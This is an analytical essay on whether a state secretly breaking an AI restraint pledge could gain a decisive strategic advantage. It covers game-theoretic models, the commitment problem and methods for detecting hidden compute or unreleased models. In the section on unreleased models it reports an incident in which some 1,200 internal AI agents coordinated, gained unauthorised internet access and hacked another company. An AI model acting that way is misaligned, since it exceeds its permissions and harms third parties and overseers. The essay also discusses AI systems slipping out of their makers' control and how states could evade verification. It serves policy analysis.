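# Whether a secret AI lead could confer a decisive strategic advantage

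## What the claim says and where it comes from

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources so large that its holder could dominate the rest of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and writers on artificial intelligence now use it for what the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI might gain. The idea matters most to a government considering a restraint pledge, a promise to limit, slow or pause its most advanced AI development. If the United States and China both made such a pledge, one might keep it (the complying state) while the other secretly carried on (the cheating state). The risk of signing depends on how much the complying state could lose. Losing some markets and going through a few uncomfortable years would be an ordinary diplomatic risk, but if the worst outcome were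 permanent subjection, few governments would sign without a very reliable way of catching a cheat.

Bostrom's definition, on page 78 of *Superintelligence*, requires technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state can have such an advantage without using it. Readers debated historical cases in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), part of an online reading group on the book. One suggested the American atomic monopoly of 1945, arguing that the United States could have ruled the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs while its enemy was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not necessarily have defeated it. The dispute can't be settled, but if sole possession of the atomic bomb is a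 doubtful case, the definition sets a very high bar.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far more capable than that, though how far is unsettled. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for anything from a system that beats the best human minds in every field to one that exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. Compute is the computing hardware and running time that developers use to build and operate AI systems. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

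A hidden lead is an advantage in AI capability that the other side does not know about or badly underestimates. One can measure it in months (the time gap) or by how much more the leader's systems can do (the capability gap). Much of the dispute is about how large a capability gap a given time gap would produce. Six months of ordinary progress might produce somewhat better software, while six months of runaway progress might produce something the other side cannot match at all.

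### From Good to Aschenbrenner

The oldest part of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument concerns how fast machines might improve. It does not by itself establish how far ahead of a rival the owner of the first such machine would be, or for how long.

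Bostrom took up that further question in 2014. If AI goes quickly from roughly human-level to far superhuman, the project that leads at the start may finish before any competitor comes close. It could then form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom asked about projects of any size, but size makes a large difference. One estimate quoted in the reading group was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied there that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A superpower's project would need a much smaller rise, because a superpower already has an army and a large share of world output. KatjaGrace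 made a similar point about 1945: the United States might have been able to dominate the world with the bomb, but a small group inside the project would have found it hard.

Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could put one project in a dominating position, especially if it surprised most other people. Keeping a lead secret is one way to create that surprise. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also expected the world to be far better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. A state that has just signed a pledge with its main rival has more reason than most to be on guard.

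Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest statement of the claim in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, which also brought it into arguments about China. He held that superintelligence would give its owner enough military superiority to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. He usually puts the necessary lead at one to three years, but finds it plausible that "mere months," his better-known figure, would be enough if an intelligence explosion happens fast. He also thought an agreement to restrain development would be extremely unstable, at least in the early phase around superintelligence, because any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to want a treaty will also see what could be gained by breaking it.

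Aschenbrenner's case is in tension with his warning, in the same essay, that security at American laboratories is so poor that China could steal their key algorithms or model weights and start its own intelligence explosion. Both can be true if the laboratories tighten their security in time. If they do not, a rival may be able to erase a lead of months by copying the files.

Amadori and colleagues call these views the "dominance doctrine", and they find them well outside Aschenbrenner's essays. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. An Anthropic pitch to investors went further, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. The pitch is weak evidence that the prediction is right, though decent evidence of what Anthropic wanted investors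 to believe. The view has also reached government. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and that President Donald Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins.

Sceptics disagree with the claim in different places:

- The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion itself.
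- Others, as Rendall and colleagues report, expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.
- The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.
- Several writers, Fearon among them, point out that brilliant inventions still have to pass through procurement and production before anyone can use them.
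- Those whom Amadori and colleagues group under the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one state the means to prevail over all the others.
- Those under the "extinction doctrine" accept most of the dominance story, but think that the winner would lose control of its own systems.

Rendall and colleagues add that the claim is worth examining closely even if it proves false, because a government that wrongly fears a disarming first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

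### Five conditions

Amadori and colleagues describe the dominance doctrine in three steps: automated AI research gives the leader a lead that nobody can close, the leader turns that lead into a decisive strategic advantage, and it uses the advantage to neutralise its opponents. The case of a broken pledge has to be divided into more steps, because it depends on secrecy, unlike an open race, and because sceptics dispute different parts of the argument. For the complying state to lose everything, five conditions must hold, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones do.

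1. **The work stays hidden at useful scale.** The cheating state has to conceal its project while giving it enough compute and enough skilled people to pull ahead. A very small project is easy to hide and may achieve nothing.
2. **The lead grows by itself.** AI systems have to do enough of the work of improving AI that progress feeds on itself. Otherwise the time gap widens by at most one month per month, for as long as the complying state stands still.
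3. **Rivals do not catch up first.** The complying state might steal the weights, imitate what it sees, or find out and restart its own programme. Other countries and companies might do the same.
4. **The lead converts into military or economic dominance.** Better AI has to become weapons, production or wealth on a scale that overwhelms a large, nuclear-armed state.
5. **The leader controls its systems and can act before rivals respond.** An advantage is of no use to a government whose AI does not obey it, or whose rival strikes, sabotages or bargains its way out while the advantage is still incomplete.

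The probability of the whole chain is a product. Writing C1 to C5 for the conditions:

P(all five) = P(C1) × P(C2 given C1) × P(C3 given C1 and C2) × … and so on to C5.

For example, if each of the five conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it has about a 3 per cent chance. So a person can think every condition more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion. However, rating each condition in isolation can make the conclusion look too unlikely. A state whose secret project has already set off runaway progress is much better placed to stay ahead and build new weapons than a state in ordinary circumstances, so those later conditions should get higher probabilities. But faster progress leaves less time to check that the systems are under control, so strongly meeting the second condition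 may make the fifth less likely to hold.

Cheating could still do harm even if a step in the chain fails. A country could use a lead that lasted two years to win a trade war or a confrontation over Taiwan, which would be a serious loss for its rivals, though far short of world domination.

It also matters which country cheats, because the two start from different positions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States has the advantage in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, a secret American project would add to an existing lead. A secret Chinese project would have to spend its first months closing the gap, and would pull ahead only if the United States kept the pledge for long enough. The following sections test the five conditions for both cases.

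### Where the US–China talks stand

As of late November 2026, the United States and China have an AI dialogue, a plan for an incident hotline, and a spoken understanding about military use, but no restraint pledge.

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first exchange on AI during a round of economic talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, he and Trump agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name that Berkowitz also reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super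 intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not imply that the talks are about ASI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both sides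 honour the agreement, it restricts only how they use AI in war and leaves them free to keep developing it. Bessent distinguished the agreement from the competition for AI supremacy and insisted that American laboratories must hold their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the same week his government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

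The hotline is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account tied to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November round settle a shared grading of AI risks, reporting deadlines and consequences for a side that fails to report. That would be a real advance in handling accidents but would do little about a hidden lead, because governments choose what to disclose through such a channel, and a cheating state would keep quiet.

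The next round of the dialogue is due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trump has said that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026), but he has also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

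## When a hidden lead turns a pledge into a prisoner's dilemma

Two governments can fail to keep an agreement even though both would be better off keeping it. The standard model of this failure is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In the usual story, the police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

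Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put the AI race into this form. They oppose racing, so they begin with the view they want to attack. Each state either races, putting speed towards AGI above its other aims, or holds back. These are the payoffs to one state, with higher numbers better (the other state's payoffs are the mirror image):

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
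|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, since it gives the state a better result whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

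The 4 goes to the state that gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the 0 to the state that has to live under it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so any arithmetic with them, including the arithmetic below, is illustrative.

The table also assumes that each state chooses without seeing the other's choice. Under a pledge, that holds only while cheating stays hidden. A complying state that caught its rival would restart its own programme, leaving the cheat with 2, less than the 3 it had before cheating. If h is the chance that cheating stays hidden until it pays off, cheating on a faithful partner is worth 4h + 2(1 − h), which exceeds 3 only if h is above one half. So with these payoffs, a pledge is a prisoner's dilemma only if a state can probably hide a large project for that long.

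### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the table three times:

| Outcome for a state | At the start | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of mutual racing, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. They list five kinds of catastrophe: AGI with the wrong goals takes over; someone misuses an obedient AGI; a state starts a war to stop its rival from building AGI; successive disruptions cause societies to collapse; people gradually hand over power to AI systems. Research on making AI follow its makers' intentions would by itself address only the first, and a race leaves less time for that research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half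 as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

All this makes the dilemma worse, and racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 4 rather than 3 against a restrained rival, and 1 rather than 0 against a racing one. The lower payoff from mutual racing does help deter cheating if cheats are sometimes caught. A caught cheat now gets 1 instead of 2, so cheating is worthwhile only if h, the chance of going undetected, is above two thirds.

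The second revision lowers the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead might not last or might not give its holder control over others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then "no longer the dominant strategy". This is true if "dominant" means strictly better in every case, since a state facing a restrained rival now gets 3 whether it races or holds back. But a state facing a racing rival still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is still weakly dominant: it is never worse and sometimes better. If s is the chance that the rival holds back, racing is worth 1 + 2s and holding back is worth 3s. Racing is worth 1 − s more, so a government with even a slight doubt about its rival's restraint should still race. Holding back can be the better choice only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint.

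If racing alone is worth 3, any chance of being caught and dropping to 1 makes cheating on a faithful partner worse than keeping the pledge. A government's fear of being caught therefore counteracts the incentive to race that comes from doubting its partner.

The third revision raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce AI's risks. Each side now does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can give up and catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has this structure, scoring mutual restraint at 10 and racing alone at 2.

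The amount of trust a stag hunt requires depends on the payoffs. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back too. The threshold is this low because holding back alone scores 0, only one point worse than mutual racing. If domination by a rival scores −100 instead, the game is still a stag hunt, but the state needs to be about 98 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, and few governments have ever been that sure of an adversary.

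The rise to 5 is also less convincing when the cheating is secret, so the final table fits an open break better than a hidden one. A state that openly abandons restraint loses the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research. A state that cheats secretly can keep them, at least for a while, and if it does, the payoff for racing alone should rise too.

### Pledges to slow down and pledges to stop

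Abraham and colleagues replace the scores with quantities that someone could in principle estimate. Their two states choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them will build AGI first. Call the payoff for being first F, and the payoff for being second, which comes from using the technology once it spreads, S. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

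(0.5 − x) × (F − S) > c

The left side is what a state gains by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose that first place is worth 100, second place 20, and x is 0.25. The gain is then 20, so mutual restraint is stable only if the danger lowers the payoff by more than 20. Secrecy probably lowers x, because a state that doesn't know it is in a race has no reason to speed up. At x = 0.05 the gain is 36. In this model, the temptation to cheat also grows as losing gets worse. If second place means subjugation, S is a huge negative number, and only an equally enormous danger could outweigh the gain.

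*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reaches the opposite result. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, there is a chance d that it loses control, which does harm D to everyone. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses L. If its rival holds back, a state should hold back too whenever d is greater than W / (W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. L is not in the formula because a state that builds alone does not suffer it. The author had help from AI models with the mathematics, but this step is short enough to check by hand. A reader objected that the benefit of winning might be greater than the harm of extinction. If it were four times as great, the threshold would be 80 per cent.

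The two models disagree because they describe different pledges. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI arrives whatever the states agree, so a state that keeps the pledge still has an even chance of coming second, and cheating reduces that chance. In the forum post, mutual restraint means that nobody builds AGI, so a state with a reliable partner is in no danger of coming second and doesn't need to cheat to protect itself. The size of the loss from coming second therefore gives a state much more reason to cheat on a pledge to slow down than on a pledge to stop, provided it expects the stop to last.

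A stag hunt can still frighten a state that doesn't trust its partner. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who imagines a rival that builds its system in secret, keeps control of it and switches it on when it is too late for the other side to start. The post replies that a stag hunt needs verification and assurance more than it needs punishment. That seems right, but in Ash's scenario verification has already failed.

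Governments also face this choice repeatedly. In a prisoner's dilemma that goes on for an unknown number of rounds, the threat of retaliation can keep both sides cooperating, though states can't retaliate against cheating they haven't noticed. AGI also weakens the threat because its arrival ends the game. In the repeated version that Abraham and colleagues build, each round carries some chance that AGI arrives, and until then the states collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI progress. If the chance is 5 per cent a round, they can expect about 19 rounds of those benefits first. If it is 50 per cent, they can expect one. Provided that mutual restraint brings better interim benefits than mutual acceleration, the shorter the expected wait, the stronger the incentive to race. A pledge is therefore likely to come under most strain when AGI looks close.

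Adding danger to these models tends to make cooperation more likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that cumulative existential and systemic risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

### When the loss has no limit

People who fear a broken pledge often say that permanent domination would be so bad that no agreement could be worth the risk. But racing can end in domination too, so one has to compare the two risks. Let p be the chance that the rival gains dominance by cheating on a pledge, q the chance that it does so in an open race, and L the loss if it does. B is the pledge's other benefits, such as fewer accidents, minus whatever the state gives up by not racing, including its own chance of winning. Signing is worth B − pL on average, and racing is worth −qL. So the pledge is worth making when

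(p − q) × L < B

Suppose p is 3 per cent and q is 2 per cent. The pledge is then worth making only if L is less than a hundred times B, so a government that thinks domination is a thousand times as bad as B is good should refuse. Now suppose q is 5 per cent. The left side is negative, and the pledge is worth making however large L is. As L grows without limit, B stops mattering and the choice depends only on whether p is below q. A state facing an unbounded loss should therefore take whichever course makes that loss less likely. That could be racing, but anyone who argues for racing has to show that it lowers the probability of the loss, and the size of the loss doesn't establish that.

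A state could also be ruined by losing control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival, so human extinction is as bad for them as being at a rival's mercy. They imagine an American government on the verge of building superintelligence. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It counts all these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would stop if a well-policed agreement cut the 20 per cent to 5. A Chinese government in the same position would reason the same way about the United States.

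Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. A government that agrees with Compton has more reason to sign, because a race increases the risk of extinction.

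Treating the loss from domination as infinite, as some would, is a mistake, and it doesn't even help the case for racing. Any positive chance of an infinite loss has an infinite expected loss, so a one-in-a-billion chance counts the same as a 50% chance. Signing and racing both come out at minus infinity, and the calculation can't rank them. Comparing p with q works for any finite L, however large. Pascal's wager has a similar problem. Pascal argued that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the rational bet even if God is unlikely to exist, but other gods might offer infinite rewards for believing in them instead. Similarly, a government that counts Chinese or American domination as an infinite loss has no obvious reason not to count extinction, or a coup at home by whoever controls the AI, as infinite too.

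Governments place a finite value on their independence. Otherwise they would spend everything they had to make conquest a millionth less likely. In the Cuban missile crisis, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war, so it was willing to risk national destruction for the sake of other goals. Domination can also be more or less severe. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the loser and might share many of the loser's values.

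A better argument for a very large L is that the loss might be permanent. Conquered nations have often recovered their independence, but a regime with superintelligence might be able to prevent that for good, and then every later generation would bear the loss. If L is that large, even a small difference between p and q matters, and it is worth paying a great deal for inspections that lower p.

### Putting numbers on the risk

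The rival gains dominance by cheating only if it decides to cheat and all five conditions from the previous section then hold. The product of the five conditions' probabilities is about 3 per cent if each is 0.5 and about 33 per cent if each is 0.8. These probabilities are illustrations, not estimates, but two people who disagreed by those 30 percentage points on each condition would differ by a factor of about ten on the conclusion. A single doubtful condition also makes a large difference, since lowering one probability from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the product from about 33 per cent to about 8 per cent.

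If the rival is certain to cheat, p is the product of the probabilities of the five conditions. If there is an even chance that it cheats, p is half as large. Judging the pledge also requires q, the corresponding probability in an open race. There the rival no longer has to hide anything, so the first condition drops out, but the rival has to stay ahead of a state that is going at full speed. Suppose that this halves the chance that rivals fail to catch up, from 0.8 to 0.4, and that everything else stays at 0.8. Then q is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20 per cent. In that case p is below q if the chance of cheating is less than about 63 per cent, and the pledge is then the safer course however bad domination would be. The answer changes if full speed is assumed to protect a state more or less than this.

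The chance that a state will cheat depends partly on what its rival seems to be doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, and so may create the race it feared. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is certain to. In 2025 they also argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and anyone could download many of the leading models.

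The payoff tables treat the two states as identical, but the United States and China are not. If the United States is ahead, China has more to fear from an open race, so its q is higher and a pledge is more attractive to it. But a secret American project would start with a lead, so China's p is higher too, and China would want good evidence that the United States had really stopped. The United States has a lower q because it expects to do well in a race, so a pledge reduces its risk of being dominated only if its p is lower still. It might be, since a secret Chinese project would start from behind.

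### Promises that a stronger state need not keep

Even if both governments work out that p is below q, they may still fail to agree because of what scholars of international relations call the commitment problem. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the best-known account. War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But no higher authority can enforce promises between states, and a state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength. Robert Powell later argued that the problem comes from large, fast shifts in power.

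For example, suppose two equally strong states divide 100 units of wealth every year. A war would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 units a year, so each can expect an average of 40 a year from fighting. An even split gives each 50, so both prefer it to war. Now suppose that next year one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning any war. From then on it can expect 80 a year from fighting and won't accept less in a settlement, so the other state can get at most 20. Even if the rising state offers all 100 units this year, the declining state does better by fighting now over any period longer than four years. Both would prefer an even split for ever to fighting now, but the rising state has no way to bind itself to that split.

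A smaller shift does not cause this problem. If the rising state's chance of winning goes only from 50 to 60 per cent, it can demand 50 a year, and the other state can still get 50, which is more than it would get from a war today.

Whether a restraint pledge holds depends largely on how quickly a lead in AI turns into power. If this happens slowly, the two sides can renegotiate as they go. If one state could go from rough equality to dominance within months, its promise to share the benefits afterwards gives the other state very little assurance, however sincere the promise is, and the other state may prefer to race, sabotage or even attack while it still can. Secrecy makes this worse because a state that can't see the shift begin may act on suspicion alone, against a rival that has kept its word. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars out of such fear, though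 they find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

Katzke and Futerman suggest addressing this dilemma with a conditional commitment, in which one state binds itself to restraint for as long as the other restrains itself. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI itself could help states make binding promises, but a pledge to hold back AGI would have to work before AGI exists. The other remedy is outside enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations, and they find few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. Sanctions would do little to a state that had already become dominant, so the complying state would have to discover the cheating early, while the other state still depended on foreign trade.

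## Whether a large AI project could stay hidden

How early a complying state could discover cheating depends on what the other state has to hide. That might be a data centre, forbidden work inside a known data centre, or the capabilities of a model it has trained but never released. The evidence that secrecy is hard is mostly about hidden data centres, and it is much weaker for the other two cases.

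### What outsiders can see

A frontier project needs chips, electricity, buildings and skilled people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty and worked out how inspectors might find the chips it covers. One H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 draws 70 megawatts before any cooling. A site that size needs a substation and large transmission lines, which satellites can photograph, and it gives off heat that they can detect. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible.

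Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. They expect clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalent chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. These are judgements, since nobody has run such a search against a government trying to hide something.

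Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips from the factory onwards over trying to find secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors who looked only for giant buildings would miss a large training run split across a group of sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

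A project's staffing could also reveal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a rival's intelligence service could notice if many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs. Many other workers, including the technicians who install the cooling, would also know something about the project. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) treat the hardware supply chain, energy, personnel and emissions as separate security problems for an American project. A rival could also discover the project through any of these.

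Katzke and Futerman conclude from signs like these that keeping a superintelligence project secret is "likely impossible given the scale required". They discuss an American project that China is watching, but the same signs would reveal a Chinese one. They also note that key information from the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Their argument is convincing for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place. It applies less to a project that could do something useful with 5,000, and they don't estimate how small a dangerous project could be.

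Chip smuggling provides some evidence of how much hardware can escape notice. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled compute is missing from the public record, although intelligence agencies may know more than the public does.

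China's total compute is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but the analysts were confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude, partly because of smuggling and the remote use of chips in other countries. With that much uncertainty, outsiders can't tell from chip counts whether a few hundred thousand are missing. A pledge would have to give inspectors access to sales records and buildings before they could learn much from the counts.

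### Forbidden work in a known data centre

A data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from above as one answering customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate the search for hidden data centres from the task of accounting for what the known ones do. In rough outline, the operator of a known data centre declares what its chips have been doing, and inspectors check some of the declared work, for example by rerunning part of it to see whether the result matches. They then add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. If too few chip-hours are left over for a violation, the data centre passes.

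Checking is hard to do without exposing secrets. Scher and Thiergart say the re-run must happen on computers that both states trust, which they call "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could reliably tell one kind of work from another using outside measurements such as power use if a capable state were trying to mislead them.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance, which would work largely independently of one another:

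- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Some researchers think that several methods of checking for hidden AI projects could each eventually provide meaningful evidence on their own. For now, a determined state could probably evade the three that depend on hardware, because engineers have yet to build or properly test much of that hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a more hopeful estimate of one to two years for equipment that could monitor data centres. Inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately, but a count doesn't show what the chips are doing. Verifying a pledge signed soon would therefore depend heavily on spies, interviews and whistleblowers.

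The success of today's detection methods depends on how many accomplices a secret project has and how loyal they are, as Baker and colleagues say of whistleblowing. Automated AI research could greatly reduce the number of accomplices. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at research, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. A government that could replace most of its researchers with AI would have far fewer people who might talk, so today's methods would lose much of their value when they were most needed.

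### A model that nobody releases

The capability of an unreleased model is easier to keep private than the building, chips and electricity used to develop it. Even if outsiders know about the building, the chips are accounted for, and the electricity use has an ordinary explanation, the developer only has to hide the model weights and some test results, which few people need to see. Companies normally use and test a model internally before they release it, so a delay is not suspicious in itself.

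Chan and colleagues warn that companies could substantially automate AI research "without external visibility". Their opinion carries some weight because several of them work at AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI for its own research or don't specify what it should report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic, for instance, reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent within months. A company that was helping its government to cheat on a restraint pledge would not publish such figures.

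AI companies used to publish more about their models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that in 2020 OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, data and training recipe, and urges companies to do so again. Rivals could use such papers to estimate what a laboratory could build next. Now they have to rely much more on the products a company sells, which show only that its best model is at least as good as the one on the market.

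An unreleased model's actions can reveal its existence. Chan and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to be completing separate tests of their hacking skills. Instead, they coordinated, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A government that can't fully control its secret model can't be sure that the model's actions won't reveal it. But the complying state can't rely on such an incident to detect the model, and a break-in shows little about how good the model is at research.

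Keeping a model secret can also weaken a pledge between two states from the day they sign it. If both promise to train nothing more powerful than the best model now on sale, but one already has a much better model in private, that state has a hidden lead without having broken any rule on training. It can add to the lead by using the model for research inside data centres that inspectors may only count. To rule this out, the pledge would have to include tests of unreleased models and checks on how the two states use them. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detecting violations, partly because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That may hold for a separate government facility, but it is much less plausible for a company that sells AI during the day and uses the same chips at night to have its systems improve their successors.

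### How much compute could escape notice

*AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under its Plan A, the two states jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can inspect. The group has also estimated how much compute China could hide.

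The group estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute by the time the deal began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it started diverting chips a year earlier and both sides were competent. The group puts an 80 per cent probability on that range, according to a reader's comment quoting the estimate under its follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*. The comments also give a median of 1.5 million H100e, which does not account for the chance of detection. That would be about 0.75 per cent of the world total in the scenario, which is about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

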